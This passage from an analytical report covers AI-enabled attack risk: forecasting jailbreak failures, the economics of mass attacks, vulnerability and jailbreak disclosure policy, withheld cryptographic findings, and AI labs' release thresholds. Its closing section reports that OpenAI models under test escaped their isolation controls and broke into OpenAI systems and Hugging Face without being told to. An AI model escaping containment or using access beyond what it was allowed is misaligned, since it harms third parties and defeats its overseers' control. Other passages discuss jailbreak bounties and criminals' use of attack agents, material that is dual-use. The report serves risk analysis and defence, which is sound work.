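| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,813 | 100 |

With 1,000 attempts each, about 18% of the attackers succeed at least once in the first world. In the second, only 1% do, but they succeed 20 times each on average. After five attempts each, the two worlds look almost identical, so the company can't tell from a short test which one it is in.

The difference affects what the company should do. If everyone has a small chance, cutting people off after 50 attempts reduces the number who succeed from 1,813 to about 100. If only 100 people can do it, 64 of them still succeed under the same limit, so finding those people is more useful than limiting attempts. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, and the tests of repeated attempts on AI agents suggest that targets vary as well.

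### Copies, variations and attackers who learn

The calculation so far assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) points out that this is rarely true of today's mass attacks, which mostly repeat one method, as script kiddies did.

The same applies to a chatbot if everybody pastes in the same text. Suppose there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the text works, and that it works either every time or never. The expected number of successes from 50,000 attempts is still 10, but there is a 0.02% chance of 50,000 successes and a 99.98% chance of none. If each attempt instead had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of working, at least one success would be practically certain. AI agents that invent a new approach for each attempt would bring mass attacks closer to the independent case.

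Lohn calculates how much protection extra defences give against independent attempts. If each of *n* defences fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts gets through all of them is

1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

If a defence fails one time in ten, adding another like it roughly offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. Lohn concludes that a few more layers can compensate for an enormous increase in attacks, but that depends on how good the layers are. With defences that fail 43% of the time, as in one of his illustrations, offsetting a millionfold increase takes 17 more. The layers also have to fail independently, but a stolen administrator's password may let an attacker through several at once.

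An attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer of them to succeed. Suppose two independent defences each fail 2% of the time. An attacker who starts afresh every time has to beat both in the same attempt, which takes 2,500 attempts on average. One who remembers how to get past each defence after beating it once needs only about 100. But if the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of making 100 attempts unnoticed is about 0.6%. Detection is therefore especially valuable against AI agents, which can revise an attack after each failure.

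Attackers can also learn from one another. JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* has evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it after someone has published a script. Once evaluators consider an attack mature, they no longer award points for the time or expertise that went into developing it.

Publication can account for most of the estimated risk for the chatbot too. Suppose ten people succeed and each has a 10% chance of posting the method online. The chance that at least one of them posts it is 65%. If someone does, and the other attackers each try the method once before the company blocks it, about 5,000 more will succeed if it works half the time. Weighted by the 65% chance of posting, that adds more than 3,200 expected successes to the original ten. A company that looks only at the success rate of people working alone would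 miss almost all of the risk.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers may test a model with a few thousand requests before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate what will go wrong at the larger scale when the test shows no failures.

Jones and colleagues use the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that the model refuses once may still get a harmful answer in one of every 1,000 tries. They call this rate the request's elicitation probability. They measure it for each request, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful, to learn which requests came closest to working.

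Jones and colleagues then look at how much worse the worst requests get as more requests are tested. They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous requests. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as that score rises. Statisticians find the same pattern in the extremes of many other quantities. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

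Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst request's probability is 1 in 1,000. Under the straight-line assumption, −ln *p* for the worst request falls by a quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Requests | −ln *p* for the worst one | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
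| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

If users send 100,000 requests of the same kind, the most effective one should get a harmful answer about one time in 50. The developer can also combine the probabilities for all the requests to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer, which can be high even if no single request works often.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. With several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, they used small sets of these requests to forecast the worst results in large ones. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all set sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close. The method underestimated the risk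 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

In the example with 10 million users, a factor of ten is the difference between 10 successes and 100. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error for the worst request was a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because checking complete answers takes much more work. A smaller experiment with complete answers gave more accurate forecasts.

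The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after a refusal, as determined attackers do. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test, but a popular chatbot may need forecasts for a million times as many. The method is better suited to estimating how often a large crowd will get harmful answers by chance than to predicting what one inventive person will find.

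### Adding and multiplying

The formula for expected successes multiplies its factors, so if any of them is zero, the result is zero. Many risk formulas work this way, including the common threat × vulnerability × impact. That formula makes sense for predicting damage, since an attack that can't succeed does none.

Guru and colleagues added the parts of their risk score for Anthropic's banned accounts instead of multiplying them. They wanted to know which users most deserved investigation, and one missing piece of evidence shouldn't remove a user from the list. If the parts were multiplied, a user who had built working malware with Claude but had no known victim yet would score zero. So would a curious beginner who produced a self-spreading attack program by accident, because the beginner had no bad intent. The company would still want to know that its model had helped make it.

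Guru and colleagues acknowledge that a score made by adding ratings no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed. Suppose an investigator rates two accounts from 0 to 10 for intent, capability and impact. The first scores 9, 9 and 0, and the second scores 5 on all three. Adding ranks the first account higher, by 18 to 15, while multiplying ranks the second higher, by 125 to 0. The first account may well be the better one to investigate. But if its zero is correct and not a gap in the evidence, the account will cause no harm, and an insurer estimating next year's claims should ignore it. A score of 60 also doesn't mean twice the danger of a score of 30, and multiplying a score by the number of accounts doesn't give the number of victims.

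Removing skill from this score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of all 832 (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means no change).

OWASP's method averages its likelihood factors, but people use the result as if it were a probability. If a flaw is only theoretically exploitable, it scores 1 on that factor. If it scores 9 on every other factor, the average is 8 out of 9, which is a high likelihood for an attack nobody can carry out. A lecture on risk scales at the University of Oslo (2021) uses OWASP's method as an example of a calculation that needs evidence from real cases. The ratings put attacks in order, but nobody has established that the step from 1 to 3 is the same size as the step from 7 to 9.

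### Why most weak targets go unattacked

All these estimates could exaggerate the danger if people have no reason to attack. Florêncio and Herley's point that mass attacks have to pay on average is a serious objection to any forecast that starts from how many people could attack. Their example of the dog's name shows how little such an attack can earn.

Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password. A program can find the dog's name online for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these three chances are independent, a thief gets into an average of one account for every million customers he targets. Anyone else who tries the same attack on those customers gets into the same account. If the account holds $100 and 100 thieves share it, each earns an average of $1 for attacking a million people.

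A customer with a terrible password is safe as long as most other customers have chosen something different, because thieves can't tell in advance who the careless ones are. Florêncio and Herley conclude that variety protects people more than strength does, so even if everyone is careless, they can be safe as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

A thief who studied one customer would find her particular weakness. But that takes work for each victim, and in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* Herley argued that such a thief has to find victims worth much more than average. Those victims are rare, because a few very rich people pull the average up so far that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

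The 2016 theft of data from Uber seems to be an example of this. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, recounts how two criminals had a programmer try a list of leaked passwords against GitHub, where companies store their software. More than 100,000 of the logins worked. The pair ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites and started at the top, with Uber. They had used only one other login by the time they were arrested, so well over 99.9% of the working logins went unused.

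Florêncio and Herley might expect many of those logins to be worth less than the effort of exploiting them, but Sanabria thinks there were too many easy targets for the number of criminals. If each login took an hour to look into, two people working full time would need about 25 years to get through the list. Cheap labour matters a great deal if the criminals only lacked time, but it makes little difference to a login that leads to nothing valuable.

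### What cheap labour changes

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) models a criminal's earnings as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing the attack. Preparing an attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less than preparing one on a program with 10 million, but far more than a thousandth as much. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and done the same thing to every victim, such as locking their files and demanding a ransom.

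Language models could change both habits, according to Carlini and colleagues. A model can look for simple flaws in obscure programs that no human criminal would bother with. It can also read a victim's files and find what that person would pay most to keep private. The researchers tested this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Their model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool did, and evidence of an executive's affair that a blackmailer could use.

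Reading the emails cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues said some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but they expected prices to fall. They also assumed the attacker was a competent criminal group, so their experiments don't show what a novice could earn.

Some attacks would lose money even with cheap labour. The dog's-name trick earns a hundredth of a cent per customer, even if only one thief tries it. If an AI model could research each customer for three cents, roughly what a tailored phishing email cost in the German university study, the thief would still spend 300 times what he earned.

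A thief with an AI agent can try a different trick on each customer, looking for a dog's name, a reused password or a gullible relative. At three cents per customer, the thief breaks even by getting $100 from one in about 3,300. Differences in how people are careless therefore protect them less than they used to.

There are now some figures for novices too. Sanabria summarises research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals who used Cairn, one of the free attack programs, and left their control panels open. Some typed instructions as crude as "fetch credit cards". About 90% of the attacks failed, but each target cost only $4.17, or roughly $50 per success. At that price, an agent could have investigated all 100,000 logins from the Uber case for about $417,000. That would have been profitable only if the logins brought in more than $4.17 each on average, and nobody knows whether they would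 have.

Florêncio and Herley's remaining points still apply. If 100 gangs run agents on the same list of passwords, they have to share the proceeds, though the victims are still harmed. A thief also needs a way to collect the money, which the man who broke into 14 companies apparently never found. The argument is about attackers who want to make a profit, so it is little help in estimating the risk from hacktivists or from beginners who cause damage out of curiosity.

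In the formula for expected successes, the share of people who try depends on what an attack costs and what it brings in, so a company can't assume it will stay at last year's level. If that share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the expected successes in the chatbot example rise from 10 to 100, even if the safeguards don't change.

Defenders can also lower the share by making success less profitable. If a bank stops 90% of fraudulent transfers, the $100 account is worth $10 to a thief, and the agent that costs three cents per customer has to succeed with about one customer in 330 to break even. Florêncio and Herley thought blocking transfers might be a better investment for a bank than helping customers protect their passwords, because it protects careful and careless customers alike.

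## Publishing weaknesses when anyone could use them

Publishing a security flaw can raise two of the numbers in the formula for expected successes, because more people try the attack and more of their attempts work. Keeping the flaw secret leaves it open to whoever finds it next. The usual compromise is for the finder to tell the product's maker first and publish later. This works best when attackers need time and skill to turn a published notice into a working attack, but AI is reducing the need for both.

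### The old bargain

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the product's maker and sets a deadline. The maker sends users a fix, called a patch, and then the finder publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder usually publishes anyway. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately.

The argument for full disclosure is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked locks in London that were reputed to be unpickable, and critics complained that he was teaching burglars. A book based on his papers argued two years later that burglars already knew far more than he could teach them. Publishing a software flaw also lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, and puts pressure on the maker. Schneier argued in 2007 that software companies ignored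 private reports, or threatened the people who sent them, until researchers began publishing.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that most users can't do much without a patch, while attackers can use the details immediately. Lipson's graph of incidents supports this argument, since most of the damage came after somebody had turned an expert's discovery into a tool.

The deadline is meant to stop the maker from stalling. CERT/CC, the coordination centre where Lipson worked, adopted a 45-day limit in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still had that limit in mid-2026. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives makers 120 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, has long allowed 90 days.

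Deadlines seem to make companies respond faster. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one company's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another began issuing security updates twice as often. However, the team was judging its own policy, and other changes over those years may have contributed. It has extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor chips that many companies had to fix together, which stayed private for 216 days.

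### From notice to attack

Attackers can use a patch to find the weakness it fixes. If the new version of a program checks the length of a customer's name and the old one didn't, the old version probably mishandles long names. A specialist used to need hours or weeks to work out an attack from a patch, and users could install the patch in the meantime.

Suppose a million machines have a flaw, and every ten days owners patch half of the machines that are still vulnerable. If attackers need 30 days to develop an attack, 125,000 machines are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. If they need one day, about 933,000 are.

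In an early test of AI agents in 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois measured how much a public description of a flaw helps an agent exploit it. Their agent, based on GPT-4, exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had the descriptions and 7% when it didn't. A year later Matthew Keeley, a security researcher, used AI models to compare the patched and unpatched code of a program for remote logins, and had a working attack within hours, before anyone had published one. Keeley is an expert, so his case is better evidence of how quickly an attack can follow a patch than of what a novice could do.

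By November 2026 Project Zero had concluded that defenders could no longer count on any delay between a patch and an attack. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls zero delay a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave. She gives no measurements, so the claim rests on the judgement of a team whose job is finding such flaws. Some attacks surely still take longer, especially on programs with several layers of defence, but makers can't tell in advance which ones will.

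Silvanovich also thinks it has become more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Her own team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. If others find a flaw at random, once every *T* days on average, the chance that someone does so within *D* days is

1 − e^(−*D*/*T*)

The table gives that chance for three deadlines and two invented rates of discovery.

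| Average time until someone else finds it | 90-day deadline | 60-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 100 days | 59% | 45% | 26% |

A long disclosure deadline adds little risk when rediscovery is rare. If somebody else is likely to find the flaw within a few months, each extra week adds significant risk, so the maker has a strong reason to fix it quickly.

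### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero has changed its rules twice since the middle of 2025. Until then, it gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch, plus 30 days for users to install it, before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). The aim was to alert companies that build on other people's software, so they could prepare to pass on the patch.

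A reader commenting on *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) pointed out that Google gains when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products, but also noted that half of the flaws listed so far were in Google's own products.

The November 2026 revision of Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* went further. Under it, the team publishes details 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists, with no extra month for users. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The limit is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

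Dropping the extra month makes sense if attackers can read the patch anyway. Withholding the explanation then mainly hinders defenders, who could use it to check whether anybody has broken in. The shorter deadline for writing the patch is riskier. Large companies can assign more staff or AI agents, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may miss the deadline, leaving users with a published flaw and no patch. The team still allows rare exceptions.

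### When delay is worth it

Delaying publication makes sense when a fix is on its way, users can't protect themselves without it, and nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. It makes much less sense if the maker has no plans to fix anything, or if users could avoid the danger by unplugging a device. Once attackers have found the flaw, keeping it secret from everyone else mostly helps the attackers.

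The finder can also publish part of what she knows, such as which product is affected and how to protect it, and withhold the method of attack. That helps if defenders can act on the warning alone. But an AI agent may be able to work out the method from the warning.

### Firesheep

In October 2010 Eric Butler, a Seattle software developer, released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. It let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's accounts on sites such as Facebook and Twitter. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a "cookie", a string of characters that the browser sends with each later request so that they don't have to keep typing their password. At the time, many sites encrypted only the login page, so on Wi-Fi without a password, anyone within range could copy a user's cookie and use the site as that user.

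Firesheep displayed the names and photographs of people whose cookies it had captured, and its user only had to double-click on one to log in as that person. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day.

Experts had known about the problem for years. Robert Graham had demonstrated a tool for the same attack at the Black Hat conference in 2007. The remedy, encrypting every page, was even older, but many site operators considered it too slow or expensive. Butler said he wanted to force them to act.

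Facebook introduced optional encryption for its whole site in January 2011, and Twitter did the same in March. Facebook didn't turn it on for everyone until 2013. Firesheep probably sped up the move to encryption, but there were other pressures. Google had already made encryption standard for Gmail in January 2010, and Facebook was also dealing with an attempt in Tunisia to steal its users' passwords.

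Waiting longer to publish the flaw would have achieved nothing, because the fix already existed, attackers knew the method and the sites had had years to respond. Releasing a tool that anyone could use is harder to defend. Butler could have demonstrated it on stage without releasing it, but Graham's demonstration three years earlier hadn't persuaded the sites, and Butler's tool frightened people because it took no skill. The release harmed the people his users attacked, most of whom had never heard of cookies. They could avoid open Wi-Fi or install an add-on that used encryption where a site supported it, but they couldn't make Facebook encrypt its pages.

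Nobody counted the victims. Taking over an account was easy, but a prankster in a café could seldom make money from it, which may have limited the harm.

### Jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure can work for AI models. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. But they warned that blocking their prompt would not stop the model from memorising text.

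Jailbreaks make this problem worse. Users can reword a blocked jailbreak, so it is unclear when the weakness counts as fixed and the finder can publish. Readers often need nothing beyond the write-up to carry out the attack. The same jailbreak may also work on rival companies' models, so telling only one developer can leave the others exposed.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a jailbreak for all its customers at once, so withholding the wording until it does so does the public very little harm. But there may be no fix to wait for if the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it.

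Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues proposed a system for reporting AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It has three parts:

- Finders would use a standard form to record which model and version they tested, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might harm.
- Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules or close their accounts.
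- A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw.

The coordination centre would handle jailbreaks that work on several models. A finder could report once instead of guessing which companies to contact, and developers could test their models before the method became public. But the centre would hold a collection of working attacks, so attackers would have a reason to break into it. It would also have to decide which companies to trust, since a small developer with poor security may need the warning most and be the most likely to leak it.

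The legal promise matters because companies' terms of use often forbid the behaviour testers have to try. A researcher who asks a chatbot for dangerous information can look just like someone who intends to use it. If she could lose her account, she may decide not to report the flaw, or may post it anonymously.

Developers have paid for jailbreaks on stricter terms. In 2025, OpenAI offered a $25,000 bounty for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company, so they couldn't publish even a general account without permission.

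Government advice on ordinary software, by contrast, favors openness. In July 2026, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies issued joint guidance, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, the agencies advise software makers against blanket non-disclosure agreements because these damage trust and stop the rest of the industry from learning.

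OpenAI has a better case for secrecy than most software makers. A jailbreak that gets instructions for making a weapon can do harm as soon as somebody copies it, and the public can't defend itself by reading the wording. Those are reasons to withhold the wording and the model's answers, but they don't explain why a finder shouldn't be able to say, once the company has had time to respond, that she succeeded, how long it took, or what general kind of weakness she used. The UK AI Security Institute already publishes how many hours its specialists needed to break a model's safeguards and keeps the jailbreaks private. Customers and regulators can use that figure, and it gives a novice very little to copy.

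If a developer refuses to fix a jailbreak, publishing its wording would embarrass the company, as Firesheep embarrassed Facebook, but could do much more harm if the topic is dangerous. The finder could instead have an independent tester confirm that the jailbreak works, then publish the confirmation without the wording.

### Restricted findings in cryptography

Anthropic published the attacks it found on HAWK and a reduced version of AES in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing them was easy because they put no system in use at risk. The September factoring records were similarly easy to publish, since experts had been telling people for years to abandon keys of that size.

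Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their more recent findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. Software patches will not remove these weaknesses, because the mathematics itself is at fault. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

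They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies had made a similar assessment without naming the algorithms. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier.

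Withholding the method seems right for now. The new standards provide a fix, but installing them everywhere will take much longer than installing an ordinary patch. A bank can replace an old algorithm without knowing how to attack it, so publishing the attack now would do little to help the bank.

It is less clear that the government should withhold the names of the affected algorithms, because a company with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the lack of information is causing panic and could lead to a rushed migration that takes important systems offline. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

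The secret also seemed to leak almost at once. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack that works on ordinary computers against the common elliptic-curve keys that secure much of the web. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks nobody can yet carry out. Neither account is confirmed. If they are right, attackers already know where to look while cautious companies wait for official confirmation; otherwise, companies may replace the wrong systems first.

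How long the method can stay secret depends on how soon others find it. Two American companies have found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether these were the same ones. In a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), an unnamed source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese company might have a capable enough model before Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems, though it would still have to look in the right place and pay for the computing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the American labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

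### Pausing the research

The US government has reportedly asked the companies to limit new research as well as keep their existing findings secret. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The sources in the Reuters story say that Google paused too, and that Anthropic has been waiting since October. VandeHei is less certain that all the companies complied. The joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause.

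According to the Reuters story, the NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding.

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped lay the foundations of modern cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers when they need time to assess a discovery and protect systems. But she argues that people can trust an algorithm only after others have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products,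 though her argument matches how cryptographers have worked for decades.

The case for a pause is that a result nobody has found can't be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could take the labs' work and build on it. A delay might also let more systems move to the new algorithms before anyone finds the next attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make these decisions because encryption is so important to national security.

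A pause works only if other capable researchers also stop, or are far behind. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. If he is right, the pause would leave American defenders knowing less than their opponents. The NSA also has divided interests, since it protects US government communications and breaks other people's codes. Soghoian notes that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it finds favours secrecy, and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

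A long pause would be especially harmful now, because organisations are choosing new algorithms that they may keep for decades and would benefit from learning about any weaknesses before they finish. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at public code-breaking, unless it defeats all the hard problems that encryption depends on. A small team working with the NSA could still look for weaknesses, but few outsiders could check its results. A Reuters source said that some non-American cryptographers could even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

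## Release decisions that turn on what a novice could do

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who can use a powerful model partly by asking how much skill a user would still need to cause a catastrophe with it. Their policies set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards before release or, at the highest levels, during development.

### Thresholds that name the attacker

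The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model reaches the second threshold if it can replace the leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

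OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. It describes the attacker in biology but not in cybersecurity.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Obtaining and using a catastrophic weapon |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a leading specialist | Developing and using a new kind of weapon |
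| OpenAI, biology, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model controls the equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a threat unaided |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Removing the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not specified | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or attacking such systems in new ways |

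The "novice" in these policies knows some science. That makes the thresholds stricter than they sound, because a model will probably help a biology graduate substantially before it can do much for someone with no lab experience.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention the attacker, but the Critical threshold covers novices in practice. A model can reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal, which even a novice could provide.

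All of these thresholds concern disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The man who used Claude to break into 14 companies caused far less harm than that.

### More capable people, more frequent attacks

OpenAI says it worries that novices in biology would make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. Suppose 30,000 people could make a certain weapon and one person in a million would want to use it. The expected number of people with both the ability and the desire is 0.03, so probably nobody has both. If AI extends the ability to 30 million people, the expected number is 30. Even if every expert succeeded and only one in a hundred newcomers did, successful attacks would become about eleven times as common. These figures are invented, and the share who want to do harm may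 differ between the groups, for example if long training filters out dangerous people.

The result also depends on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world where the best AI models are those from 2023, so it doesn't count any help those models already gave.

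A fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raises that chance by 30%. Each model looks like a modest step when compared only with its predecessor, but by the fifth the novice's chance is 3.7%, almost four times what it was in 2021.

A fixed baseline becomes less useful over time for predicting what one company's release decision will change. If another developer's model already offers the same help without safeguards, withholding a new model may not make anybody safer.

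### Novices in the laboratory and at the keyboard

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do this kind of laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some irrelevant, but no instructions beyond the goals. A randomly chosen half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety filters, while the others had only the ordinary internet.

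Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, this is weak evidence in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely to finish as the others to 2.6 times as likely. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

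The participants' intermediate progress suggests that AI helped a little. Those with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

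The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by contrast, found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 57 novices worked at computers on eight sets of difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, they also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

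Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better models don't explain the gap. The main reason is probably that the computer study scored written answers, which a model can supply directly. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a novice could have improved her score by copying more. Lab work also takes a steady hand and a sense of what healthy cells look like, which a novice can't copy from a model.

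The laboratory trial also counted only people who succeeded at all three core tasks. A novice with a 40% chance at each task completes all three 6.4% of the time. At 50% per task, that rises to 12.5%, and at 80%, to 51%. Completion can therefore stay low while models improve, then climb quickly once they help with every task. This is one reason a trial of 2025 models offers limited reassurance in 2026. On the other hand, neither study required anyone to obtain restricted materials, avoid the police or use a weapon.

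### Deciding from written tests

A company that releases several models a year can't run an eight-week laboratory trial for each. OpenAI relied mainly on four sets of questions to decide whether its latest large model, Astra, reached the High level in biology (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Each set has a threshold based on experts' scores.

| What the questions cover | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
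|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may be able to correctly answer a question it refuses. Astra passes three thresholds if refusals count as correct and two if they don't.

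OpenAI considers a lack of hands-on skill one of the main obstacles for a novice, but written questions test that skill only indirectly. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High and acknowledged that laboratory trials might change that conclusion. Assuming the worst is reasonable when the safeguards already exist and few customers need the blocked answers. The drawbacks are far greater when the decision could stop a company from developing its best model.

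### Astra and the rule to halt

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident influenced how OpenAI handled Astra.

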